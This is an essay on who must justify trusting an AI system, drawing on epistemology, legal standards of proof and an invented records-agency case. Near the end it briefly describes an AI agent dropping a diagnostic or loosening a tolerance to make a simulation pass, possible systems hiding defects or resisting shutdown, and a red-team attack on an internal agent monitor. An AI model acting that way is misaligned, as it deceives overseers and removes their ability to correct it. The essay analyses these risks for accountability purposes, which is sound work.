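# Who must justify trusting an AI system when developers and challengers hold unequal evidence

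## What is in dispute when people disagree about trusting an AI system

A frontier AI system is one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose AI of its day. Companies and public bodies give such systems work that people used to do, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system can be trusted with that work. The developer, the company that built the system, usually says it can. Outside researchers, regulators or the people whom a failure would hurt may disagree, but the developer tends to hold far more of the evidence than they do.

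The question of who must justify what, and to whom, is much older than AI. Lawyers discuss it as the "burden of proof". In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, philosophers debate two competing starting rules. Under a prior-grounding rule, nobody may trust or claim anything until they have adequate evidence for it. Under a default-and-challenge rule, a belief or claim is in good standing until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it. Neither rule is much use until the parties know what they disagree about, and disputes over AI often involve more than one question.

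### The records agency: an invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A public agency that keeps records may hand part of its work to an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little to no human oversight. The agency worries about unauthorised action, meaning anything the agent does without permission, such as changing a file unrelated to its task. The developer makes a claim about how rare this is, and someone outside the company disputes it.

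| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Work the agency may hand over | 10,000 tasks a month |
| The developer's claim | at most 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks |
| What the agency gains by relying, if the claim is true | 200,000 dollars |
| What the agency loses by relying, if the claim is false | 1.8 million dollars |
| Cost to the developer of documenting the claim | 50,000 dollars |
| Cost to a challenger of disproving the claim from outside | 2 million dollars |

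The gain and the loss are both relative to leaving the work as it is.

### Believing an output, relying on a system, accepting a claim

Suppose the agent tells a clerk that a deed dates from 1987. She can decide whether to believe it by opening the deed, but she learns very little from that check about whether the agent's other outputs are correct.

Relying on the agent for the monthly work is a decision to act. That decision should depend on how the agent performs on tasks like the agency's, with the agency's files and permissions, and on how much of any damage staff could undo. Test scores from elsewhere are of limited help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on standard tests (benchmarks) cannot by themselves reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

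The developer's claim about the system is true or false whether or not the agency ever uses the agent. Assessing it requires knowing how the developer ran its tests, what it counted as unauthorised, and whether its monitoring would have caught any unauthorised actions that occurred. Auditors do this kind of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

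People can easily confuse one of these with another. A developer changes the subject if it answers doubts about its claim by showing a hundred correct dates, and so does a challenger who finds one wrong date and concludes that the agent oversteps its permissions.

A person can also reasonably accept a claim about a system without relying on the system, or rely on the system without accepting the claim. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) describes a man who arrives to clean his sibling's gutters and finds that only the sibling's ladder is long enough. Without good evidence that the ladder is safe, he should stay off it, because he values his life more than clean gutters, but he can remain agnostic about whether it is safe. In a variant, an insurer allows him to climb only if the ladder passes a particular test. If nobody runs the test, he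 may rationally believe that the ladder is safe and still be wrong to climb it. Similarly, an official at the records agency could be convinced by the developer and still be right not to rely on the agent. If staff approved every action before it took effect, however, the agency could use the agent without accepting the developer's claim.

### The four roles

The *developer* builds the system and makes the claim. The *relying party*, here the agency, is the person or body that acts on the system's work and bears some of the loss if it fails. A *challenger* is anyone outside the developer who disputes that the system is fit to rely on. The *judge* settles the dispute and may be a court, a regulator or a purchasing committee.

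An agency that decides for itself whether to adopt the agent is both relying party and judge, and it has to consider its budget while it judges. The citizens whose files the agent handles stand to lose too, but they do not choose whether to rely on it, and they enter the dispute only if they become challengers.

### Who sees what

Evidence asymmetry exists when one party holds, or can obtain cheaply, evidence that another cannot get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) counts seven sources of it in AI disputes, among them the model, the data, the documentation and the logs of actual use. Roughly, the parties see the following:

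- **Developer:** the model's internals and training data, the live systems in which the model runs, agent logs, incident reports, internal test results, and the staff who can explain them.
- **Challenger:** whatever the developer has published, and whatever answers the model gives to the challenger's own queries.
- **Relying party:** the results of the tasks it has handed over so far, its own records of them, and what the developer has told it.
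- **Judge:** what the others put forward.

Outside testing only slightly narrows the gap in evidence between developers and challengers. Companies increasingly cite external evaluations as a sign that their models are safe enough to deploy, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators can often only query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) object that most third-party testing has examined a copy of the model through an external interface, while many of the risks depend on how the developer uses and supervises its models internally.

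A few outsiders have recently gained more access to developers' systems. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this person found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had the means to look for these flaws itself with modest effort, but it did not yet have the evidence of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models behave as they do. A developer may therefore hold nearly all the existing evidence about a system and still not have enough to justify trusting it.

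### The burden to have evidence and the burden to give it

Aijaz and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "the burden of proof is on you." The *burden to have evidence*, which they call the attitudinal burden, is the duty to possess enough support for one's position. The *burden to give evidence*, which they call the dialectical burden, is the duty to present support in a discussion or proceeding. They compare this to a visa, which a foreign visitor needs in order to be in the United States at all but has to show only on certain occasions, such as at Newark airport.

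In the records case, the developer needs adequate support for "at most 1 in 10,000" as soon as it believes the figure, even if nobody ever asks. The agency also needs support if it acts as though the figure were true. Whether either of them has to show that support to anyone else is a separate question.

Only the duty to give evidence, not the duty to have it, can move from one party to another. The duty to have evidence concerns whether it is proper for a particular person to hold a particular view. It continues after it is met, just as a visitor who has a visa still needs one, and one person's evidence does not settle whether somebody else's view is reasonable. The duty to give evidence belongs to a stage in a discussion. It falls on whoever should speak next if the discussion is to make progress, so it can lapse or change hands. Aijaz and colleagues imagine a drill sergeant who insists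 that a recruit is not in pain. The recruit had a girder fall on him and reminds the sergeant of it. Both of them now have this reason to believe the recruit is in pain, so the sergeant owes an argument if he still denies it.

The two burdens can also fall on different people. A normally reliable person who glances at the window and reports rain may not have looked carefully enough to have good grounds, but it can still be up to the doubter to show that it is dry. Similarly, an AI developer might be right that the challenger must make the next move and yet lack adequate support for its own claim.

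Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that good reasons for burdening one side more than the other are much rarer than people suppose. If the aim is only to find the truth, any evidence that raises the probability of a statement lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount, so it makes no sense to hold one side to a stricter standard. Aijaz and colleagues accept this for the burden to have evidence. They say that burden becomes uneven only when something other than truth is at stake and one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, climbing an unsafe ladder is worse than leaving the gutters dirty because you wrongly distrusted a safe one. But a driver who reaches a fork in the road, late for an appointment, loses as much by wrongly turning left as by wrongly turning right, so evidence for either turn has to meet the same standard. The burden to give evidence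 is uneven far more often, because people have limited time and it is wasteful to make everybody argue for everything.

The weight of the burden of having evidence depends only on how strong the evidence must be. According to Aijaz and colleagues, the weight of the burden of giving evidence also depends on how pressing the obligation is and how easily a reasonably well-placed party could meet it. The $50,000 and $2 million figures in the records case bear on how easily the obligation could be met, not on how much evidence the claim needs.

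### What lawyers mean by the burden of proof, and how much proof is enough

Courts distinguish the burden of production, which is the obligation to come forward with evidence, from the burden of persuasion. The party that bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) depended on this distinction. A coal miner had claimed disability benefits for black lung disease, and on some issues the two sides' evidence was evenly balanced. Under a Labor Department rule, claimants won such ties. The Court struck down the rule because the governing statute put the "burden of proof" on the party seeking an order, and the Court held that this phrase meant the burden of persuasion. Following an 1833 Massachusetts decision, the Court also explained that the burden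 of persuasion generally stays with the same party throughout a case. Once that party has made a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to succeed if nobody answers it, the burden of production passes to the opponent.

Aijaz and colleagues class both legal burdens, persuasion and production, as burdens to give evidence. A prosecutor, for example, has to make the case for guilt in court, whatever she privately believes. The burden of persuasion stays with one party because the law fixes it there, which doesn't make it a burden to have evidence rather than to give it. An institution that settles AI disputes could fix the burden of persuasion to one party or let it shift.

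A *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote that it serves to set how confident the fact-finder should be and to divide the risk of error between the parties. American law has three main standards. In an ordinary dispute about money, a preponderance of the evidence is enough, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for allegations of fraud and deportation cases, among others.

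Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and the Court had to choose a standard of proof. It found a preponderance of the evidence too weak, because a wrongful commitment would injure Addington far more than a wrongful release would injure the state. It also declined to require the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is uncertain and Burger doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous. The records agency faces a similar difficulty, because it wants to know how an agent will behave next month. A judge who insists on near-certainty about that may be asking for evidence that nobody could produce, and the choice of standard would then decide the dispute before anyone examined the evidence.

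### Defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief or claim. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath counts a reduction in support as defeat, and points out that the original ground remains but no longer supports the belief or claim as it did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the two main kinds with examples about a sheep and factory parts.

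A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her there are no sheep there. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the support for a claim is unreliable. For example, a visitor to a factory sees parts that look red, but the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal cracks. The parts may well be red, but their appearance no longer gives the visitor a reason to think so.

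Logs showing that the agent changed files outside its tasks ten times as often as the developer said would be a rebutting defeater for the developer's claim. Proof that the developer's monitor could not detect one whole class of unauthorised action would be an undercutting defeater, and would leave the true rate unknown. In the records case, rebutting the claim from outside costs 2 million dollars, but a challenger who happened to learn of the gap in the monitor could undercut it for much less. Challengers can also attack a premise. If the developer argues from tests on tasks like the agency's, and the test tasks turn out to have been much simpler, the argument loses that premise, although the claim may still be true.

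Some defeaters are misleading. In a well-known example, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then says that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement is a reason to doubt the witness until it emerges that she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Because defeaters can themselves be defeated, a judge who ends the discussion at the first good objection may do so too early.

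Some facts can undermine a belief without the believer knowing about them. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at the one real barn. His belief that he sees a barn is true, and reasonable given his evidence, but most philosophers would deny that he knows it. An incident report that the developer filed but never published could put the agency in Henry's position. The agency might have decent grounds for believing the claim, and the claim might even be true, but seeing the report would remove those grounds.

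## Two starting rules: evidence first, or trust until challenged

A defeater can only take away justification that somebody already has. Under the prior-grounding rule, people have to earn it with evidence, while under the default-and-challenge rule they start with it. The epistemologist Michael Williams compared the two rules in *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) and defended default-and-challenge.

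### The prior-grounding rule and its regress

Williams arrived at the prior-grounding rule by asking what an old argument for scepticism, named after the ancient sceptic Agrippa, assumes. When someone claims to know something, the sceptic asks what justifies the claim. Any answer is another claim, so the sceptic asks what justifies that too. The claimant can give reasons forever, stop at an unsupported claim, or reuse a claim that was already in question. According to the sceptic, none of these justifies anything, and the same questions work against almost any claim, so a rational person should suspend judgement about nearly everything.

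Suppose the developer in the records case supports its claim of "at most 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks" with test logs. The logs are only as reliable as the monitor that wrote them, so a sceptic asks how the engineers know the monitor catches everything. They reply that they planted some unauthorised actions and the monitor found them all. The sceptic then asks how they know the planted actions resemble those an agent would really take. Eventually the engineers will either run out of evidence or cite the logs again, even though the sceptic was questioning those logs in the first place.

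Williams thinks these questions do damage only if people have already accepted a particular picture of justification. Cíntora (2011), in *Brief commentary on Michael Williams' Criticism of Agrippan Scepticism*, quotes the four parts into which Williams divides it. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Nobody gets personal justification for free. People earn it by being responsible about what they believe.
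2. It is never responsible to believe something on less than adequate grounds.
3. Grounds are evidence, meaning propositions that count in favour of the truth of the belief.
4. It is not enough that good evidence exists somewhere. The believer must possess it and use it properly, and it must make the belief very likely to be true.

These conditions together lead to the regress. A person's evidence consists of propositions that he must also believe responsibly, so he needs evidence for each of them, and so on, and none of the conditions ends the sequence.

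Williams distinguishes being responsible from being "adequately grounded". A belief is adequately grounded if the method that produced it is reliable, whether or not the believer can show this. A careful person can rely on evidence that turns out to be false, and a person with good eyesight can form reliable beliefs without knowing how eyes work. The prior-grounding rule would not count the person with good eyesight as a responsible believer, because it requires responsible believers always to have evidence they could cite.

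Williams also complains that the rule treats the two sides of a dispute very unequally. Claimants are permanently obliged to cite evidence, which gives challengers "a standing licence to request that it be cited". A challenger needs no evidence of her own and doesn't even have to think the claim is false. Cíntora answers that this isn't odd, because anyone who claims to know something should expect to be asked why. That seems right about the first request, but Williams is objecting to a licence that stays in force after every answer. In the records case, the developer spends 50,000 dollars documenting its claim, and a challenger can then ask "how do you know that?" about each page at no cost.

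Machuca disputes that the sceptic depends on the prior-grounding rule. In *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, he argues that an Agrippan sceptic need not accept the standards of justification his argument uses, because he argues from his opponents' commitments. If Machuca is right, giving up the rule helps only people who give it up consistently. Someone who still demands evidence first from everybody else remains open to Agrippa's questions about his own claims.

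### The default-and-challenge rule

Williams takes his alternative from criminal law. A legal system can treat an accused person as guilty until he proves his innocence, or presume him innocent until his accuser proves guilt. Williams thinks belief should work like the presumption of innocence. People are entitled to their beliefs and assertions unless there is an appropriate defeater, which must identify a reasonable and relevant way they could be mistaken. Saying that anyone can be wrong about anything isn't enough. Williams regards Agrippa's questions as challenges of this unspecific kind, so on his view nobody has to answer them.

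Cíntora and Ornelas (2013), in *Trading one Kind of Dogmatism for Another*, report that Williams recognises two main kinds of defeater, which roughly match rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Williams also counts reasons to suspect that someone formed a belief irresponsibly as defeaters, so a challenger could object that a person was careless even if the method was sound.

Claimants still have substantial obligations under the default-and-challenge rule. According to Williams, a person who claims to know something commits himself to the belief being adequately grounded, meaning that a reliable method produced it, but not to having already established this. A developer that publishes "at most 1 in 10,000" therefore vouches for its testing method from the day of publication. If the method was bad, the developer has broken that commitment even if nobody ever challenges the figure. The rule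 only allows the developer to wait until someone gives it a reason before showing that the method was good.

The comparison with criminal law helps Williams less than it seems to. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, point out that a court that presumes a man innocent takes no position on whether he is. It treats him as innocent to protect people's liberties. In one of their examples, police found marijuana in the pocket of Chris Fowlie, the president of a New Zealand organisation for reforming the marijuana laws. The judge decided that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. A court that mainly wanted to know whether Fowlie had marijuana would not have excluded the evidence. So the presumption of innocence is a good model for how to treat a person while a question is open, but it gives no reason to think that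 an unchallenged claim is true.

### Brandom's entitlements and Wright's

Williams acknowledges a debt to Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994). As Cíntora and Ornelas describe Brandom's view, to say that a person knows something is to credit them with certain commitments and entitlements in a conversation with others. The participants take some of these entitlements for granted without argument, though the entitlements remain open to criticism. Such an entitlement is a kind of social standing that a person can have without having investigated anything themselves.

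Crispin Wright also defends a different kind of entitlement that needs no evidence. His half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004) concerns what he calls cornerstones. A proposition is a cornerstone for an area of thought if someone without warrant for it could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. (A warrant is whatever makes it appropriate, all things considered, to accept something.) "There is a material world" is a cornerstone for beliefs about hands and tables. A cornerstone for beliefs about history is that the world did not come into existence today, complete with fossils and false memories. Sceptics argue that nobody can get evidence for a cornerstone without already relying on it.

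Wright is willing to grant them this, but he notices a gap in their reasoning. They have shown at most that nobody can get evidence for cornerstones, but they need to show that nobody has a warrant for them. He proposes that people have another kind of warrant, which he calls entitlement. In *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, Wright (2014) explains that entitlement consists neither in having evidence nor in any achievement like seeing or remembering that something is so. Elsewhere he compares entitlements to welfare benefits, which people receive without working for them.

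Brandom describes assertions that other speakers let pass, and a speaker can lose the entitlement when somebody objects. Wright describes background assumptions that most people never state, and a person's right to them does not depend on what others in the conversation allow. Wright must also argue, for each assumption, that some kind of enquiry would be impossible without it. Cíntora and Ornelas add that Williams's defaults change with the context, while Wright's do not. Wright's later view is less rigid. Wright (2012) says in *Replies Part IV* that all enquiry rests on things people accept without evidence, some of them general and others specific to the particular enquiry.

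Wright also stays closer to the prior-grounding rule than Williams does. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, imagines waking up to a bright light outside the bedroom window. Whether the light is evidence of a setting full moon or of a stationary car's headlight depends on what the sleeper knows about the lunar cycle and the bedroom's position. A "conservative" about some kind of evidence thinks it likewise supports nothing until a person has warrant for the background assumptions. A "liberal" thinks it is enough to have no reason to disbelieve those assumptions. James Pryor takes the liberal view of some basic kinds of perception, and Williams's rule resembles that view. Wright is a conservative who thinks a person can have the prior warrant without having to earn it.

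In the records case, a conservative would say that the developer's logs support its figure only if there is already some warrant for trusting the monitor. A liberal would require only that nobody has reason to distrust the monitor. Wright's free entitlements probably wouldn't help the developer here. He defends them for assumptions that enquiry requires, and people can enquire into the agent's behaviour without taking one company's monitor on trust, because they can test it.

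### Whether defaults are dogma

Cíntora charges that "default entitlement" is a polite name for unjustified dogma. If someone makes a claim and an opponent can't disprove it, the claimant has won the exchange but has gained no reason to think the claim is true. It may have survived only because both share the same assumptions. People interested in truth want to know whether the method behind a belief is reliable, and agreement between speakers can't establish that.

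Williams can answer that his rule does not ignore reliability, because the claimant is committed to his method being reliable. If it was, the belief was well grounded all along, and otherwise the believer was merely blameless. This is a reasonable defence of the believer, but it doesn't help anyone deciding whether to rely on him, because they can't tell whether a blameless person's method is good until somebody checks it.

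Cíntora concludes that the prior-grounding rule is the better account of justification even if it ends in scepticism, but he openly defends holding some beliefs, or dogmas, without justification. With Ornelas, he suggests that these might include the criteria of proper evidence and of rational belief. Both sides therefore accept that people have to start from some beliefs without prior grounds, but they disagree about whether those beliefs count as justified. This disagreement matters less to a purchasing committee than to an epistemologist, because the committee has to stop asking for evidence at some point whichever rule it adopts. If it followed the prior-grounding rule without exception, it would have to reject the challenger's evidence along with the developer's.

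Wright rejects the idea, which he associates with Gilbert Harman, that enquirers may begin from any assumptions they like and let experience correct them. He argues that if there is no evidence for or against an assumption, results that depend on it are credible only on condition that the assumption holds. To remove that condition, somebody has to explain why the assumption is reasonable. For example, an engineer could reasonably say, "if the monitor catches everything, the rate is below 1 in 10,000", but that is weaker than the developer's claim.

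Another of Cíntora's objections is harder to answer. Williams counts only reasonable and relevant challenges, and somebody has to decide which ones qualify. Cíntora imagines a community of "scientific creationists", or of followers of Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. Its members could dismiss every objection to their core beliefs as absurd or heretical and explain away any awkward observations. If anyone complained about this way of arguing, the members could say they were entitled to it too.

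Williams raises much the same worry about Wright. If people may accept cornerstones without evidence, he asks, what stops them from accepting theological doctrines or something more eccentric? Wright replies that Williams has the same problem. If the hypothesis that leprechauns exist can't be the starting point of a legitimate enquiry, Williams also has to explain why. Wright admits that the distinctions they both need are "yet to be drawn".

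Criminal courts partly protect against abuse of a default by dividing power. The accused is presumed innocent, but a judge decides which evidence is relevant. Cíntora's creationists benefit from the default and also decide what counts as a challenge to it. Separating those two powers would make a default much harder to abuse, but it would not solve the philosophical problem, since a judge can share the community's prejudices.

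### The colour-pill trial

Cíntora also uses a case of Wright's that challenges the default rule without relying on general scepticism. A man knowingly takes part in a double-blind trial of a new hallucinogen that affects only colour vision. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo, and nobody has any information about who got which. The researchers have told the participants that the drug temporarily inverts colour experience. The man looks at a wall, and it looks red to him.

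Normally this would be a good reason to believe that the wall is red, but in the trial it is no reason at all. Suppose the wall is either red or green and the drug swaps the two colours. The probability that the wall looks red to him is 1/2 whichever colour it is, so its looking red does not change the probability that it is red. If only one participant in ten had received the drug, a red wall would be nine times as likely as a green one to look red to him, and its looking red would still be fairly strong evidence.

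The man has no reason to believe that his colour vision is inverted, because the chances are even. He should be open-minded about it, and according to Wright, that is enough to remove the support his eyesight gave him. So the default rule is wrong if it lets him trust his eyes until he has reason to believe they are misleading him.

If balanced evidence about a man's eyesight removes the support, Cíntora asks, why shouldn't having no evidence at all remove it too? Everybody would then need independent evidence that their eyes work before trusting them, as the prior-grounding rule requires.

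A defender of Williams has a good reply to the original case. Williams counts grounds for *suspecting* that a belief was formed unreliably as a defeater, and a one-in-two chance of having taken a drug that inverts colours is surely such a ground. The default rule can therefore handle the trial if it isn't worded too strictly. It can also resist Cíntora's further step, because the calculation depends on the participant's knowledge that half of the group received the drug. Someone outside the trial has no such figure and need not put the chance that her vision is inverted at one half.

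This doesn't fully solve the problem, because she might consider the question and find that she has no view. Wright gives the example of someone who works out the capacity of a garden water tank by measuring its sides. The result depends on the tape measure being accurate, the tank being regular and the measurer's hand being steady. If she is open-minded about whether the tape is accurate, she has to be open-minded about the capacity too. She can gain some confidence in the tape by measuring one edge several times. If she gets the same answer each time, the tape is probably not stretching, but to conclude this she has to assume that the edge isn't changing. Whatever she measures, she relies on some condition that the measuring doesn't confirm. The developer's logs have the same limitation, because a log with no unauthorised actions could result from either a perfectly behaved agent or a monitor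 that detects nothing.

Wright's own solution separates having a warrant from being in a position to claim one. A child at the zoo who sees zebras can know that they are zebras without ever wondering whether they are disguised mules. The default rule is right about her, since it would be absurd to make her investigate. But if an adult *claims* to know that they are zebras, somebody can ask whether she assumes that her eyes are working and that the animals are not disguised. She can't reply that she has no view and that nobody has given her a reason to doubt it. She has to say "of course", and then either defend that commitment or admit that she is taking it on trust. The regress could then start again, and Wright hopes to stop it with his free entitlements.

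The distinction between having a justification and claiming to have one seems correct, whether or not Wright's entitlements succeed, and it limits how far the default rule can support a public claim. Wright rules out a developer answering the question of whether its monitor catches everything by saying only that nobody has shown otherwise.

### Whether every challenge needs an answer

The dispute so far has mostly been about when people are justified in believing something. A related dispute is about what they owe each other in conversation. In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, Rescorla (2009) calls Williams, Brandom, Jonathan Adler and Adam Leite "dialectical foundationalists". They hold that some assertions do not need a defence just because somebody challenges them, and that a speaker who makes such an assertion shifts the burden of proof to the questioner. "Dialectical egalitarians" hold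 that speakers must defend any assertion that somebody challenges. Rescorla defends a broadly egalitarian position.

This doesn't quite bring back the regress. Under the prior-grounding rule, a belief needs an endless series of supporting beliefs whether or not anyone asks for them. For an egalitarian, the duty to defend an assertion arises only when somebody asks, so it ends when the questioner stops. The duty also applies only to assertions, so a speaker who cannot satisfy a relentless questioner may have to withdraw what he said, but not necessarily stop believing it.

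Philosophers can leave a question open for centuries, but a purchasing committee has to decide by a deadline. If it had to wait until every question was answered, one patient questioner could block any decision and keep things as they are. An institution that adopted the egalitarian rule would therefore need another rule for when an answer is good enough.

Williams's rule has the opposite weakness. The standard examples in this literature involve hands, walls and zebras, which both parties can look at. It is fair to expect someone who can see the wall to give a specific reason for doubting its colour, but less fair to expect one from someone outside the room, who may only be able to ask.

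### Uneven burdens where truth is the aim

Dare and Kingsbury object to the assumption, which they find in textbooks and in philosophers from Berkeley onwards, that in almost any disagreement one side has to prove its case and the other wins by default. They think an uneven burden is legitimate only if it serves the aim of the discussion. A formal debate is a contest of skill, so a bad argument can reasonably stand until the other team rebuts it. In matters of safety, people care more about avoiding one kind of mistake than about finding the truth. For example, Dare and Kingsbury put the burden on the person who vouches for a gutter-cleaner's ladder because of the danger, whereas the usual view puts it on him because he made the assertion.

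Where truth is the aim, they expect the burden to be even except in a few special cases. They illustrate the danger of an uneven burden with the history of peptic ulcers. In the early 1980s doctors blamed ulcers on excess stomach acid and prescribed antacids and bland food. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting research linking ulcers and gastritis to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one of Marshall's studies, every participant with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium and nobody without gastritis did. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions for its 1983 annual meeting, including Marshall's. A double-blind trial in 1988 compared antibiotics with the standard treatment and clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

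Dare and Kingsbury conclude that gastroenterologists placed too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory by treating the acid theory as the default. But Williams's rule, properly applied, would not have protected the acid theory for eleven years. Marshall and Warren had a specific challenge backed by data, so its defenders owed them an answer from 1983. By dismissing the challenge, the defenders behaved rather like Cíntora's creationists. The episode is a real example of people who hold a default view raising the standard of proof for anyone who questions it, though it can't show how often this happens.

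### Having evidence and giving it

Aijaz and colleagues believe they can reconcile Dare and Kingsbury with everyone else by distinguishing the burden to have evidence from the burden to give it. They discuss a remark by the philosopher William Lycan, who said that if something is not obviously impossible, the burden of proof is on whoever says it is impossible. If he means the burden to have evidence, he is saying that people may believe something is possible with no evidence at all, which Aijaz and colleagues consider very controversial. If he means the burden to give evidence, he is saying only that metaphysicians should vote for "possible" if they had to vote today, and needn't look for more arguments until somebody tells them something new, which is much easier to accept.

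The distinction greatly weakens Williams's complaint about the standing licence, because a developer can have a strict duty to hold good evidence for its figure without owing an answer to everyone who asks. It also means that an egalitarian about assertions no longer seems forced to be a sceptic about beliefs.

| Position | Does a person need evidence in order to believe? | When does a person have to give evidence? |
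|---|---|---|
| Prior-grounding rule | Yes | Whenever somebody asks |
| Williams | Not until there is a defeater | After an appropriate challenge |
| Rescorla | A separate question | Whenever somebody challenges an assertion |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Yes, to a standard that depends on the purpose | When the discussion needs it in order to make progress |

It is less clear that the distinction between having and giving evidence reconciles Aijaz and colleagues with Dare and Kingsbury. Aijaz and colleagues read Dare and Kingsbury as talking about having evidence. But Dare and Kingsbury define the burden as a requirement to argue for one's position or provide evidence for it, and they say their view also covers burdens that pass from speaker to speaker, which sounds like a duty to give evidence. If so, the two sides still disagree about how often uneven duties to give evidence help people find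 the truth. Aijaz and colleagues think they regularly do. For example, it would waste time to demand proof from somebody who remarks that dinosaurs are extinct. Dare and Kingsbury could accept uneven duties wherever they help, but they expect such cases to be exceptional. Who is right depends partly on how discussions actually go, which individual examples can't settle.

The colour-pill trial shows what else the distinction leaves unresolved. Nobody asks the participant anything, so he has no duty to give evidence and there is no burden to shift, yet he still loses his reason for believing that the wall is red. Williams, Wright and Cíntora disagree about whether he would have needed a reason to trust his eyes if there had been no trial. Williams says he would not have needed one until there were grounds for suspicion. Wright says he would have needed a warrant, and that he had one without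 evidence. Cíntora says he would have needed evidence. Deciding who should speak next does not settle this disagreement, which is about what it takes to have adequate support.

If the rules of discussion excuse the developer from answering a bare "prove it", the listener's position doesn't improve either. The records agency has the same support for the figure as it had before anybody spoke.

Nobody applies the default rule to everything. Wright says that a person who was liberal about every kind of proposition and every kind of evidence would be condoning "an open flood of epistemic irresponsibility". He thinks the sensible question is which assumptions people may take for granted for a particular kind of claim and evidence. Where an assumption needs independent evidence, he finds it plausible that what people have at stake affects how much evidence they need and how good it has to be. He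 is less sure that higher stakes could create a need for evidence where there was none.

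## Whether an AI system qualifies for trust by default

The default-and-challenge rule is most familiar from testimony, the philosophers' word for learning something because somebody said it. People learn almost everything they know about history, medicine or distant countries this way, and they check very little of it. According to the philosopher Tyler Burge, a person may accept anything that someone presents as true and that she understands, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge thinks people have this entitlement a priori, meaning that it doesn't depend on evidence about how honest people are. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2018) sets out Burge's argument and raises three doubts about it, and Anna-Sara Malmgren finds Burge's case unconvincing. C. A. J. Coady defended a similar default on the grounds that nobody could personally check enough reports to establish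 that testimony is generally reliable, since most of the checks would rely on what other people had said.

Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility*, argues that hearers may not assume without evidence that an arbitrary speaker is trustworthy, and must monitor speakers for trustworthiness. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, replies with research on how well people detect lies, which implies that monitoring a speaker is about as reliable as trusting her blindly. This is a problem for Fricker, but it should not reassure anyone facing a doubtful source, since watching the source closely won't help much. An AI system gives its user even less to watch because, as Lange (2025) points out in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, it lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that can warn people about a human expert.

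### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

Strictly speaking, an AI system may not give testimony. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) notes that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, and he presumes that current AI systems have no such mental states. He proposes treating them as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of how they resemble people and how they differ. The usual reasons for trusting people by default are shared interests, sanctions for lying and long experience, so those are the points on which to compare AI systems with people.

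People who live and work together usually gain from giving each other accurate information. An AI system has no such stake in its user's affairs, and Bell mentions that training can make it less accurate because large language models tend towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Lange, however, suggests that an AI system might have fewer conflicts of interest than a human expert because it feels no social or economic pressure. This is a fair point about the system itself, but the company that trains it also wants to sell it.

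Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory examines sanctions in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), using the example of a failed physics simulation that somebody has to rescue. Loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem might make the program finish. A human scientist knows that such a shortcut could damage her career. An AI agent might take the same shortcut, but it has no career to damage. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

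DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that nobody punishes autopilots either, and that the law can hold the company responsible instead. But liability affects what an agent does only through the controls the company installs beforehand, so a relying party needs to know about those controls as well as who would pay. He also considers whether future systems might care about their own survival or reputation and so be deterred by penalties. He thinks this is possible in principle but not obviously safer, because such a system might hide its defects or resist being shut down.

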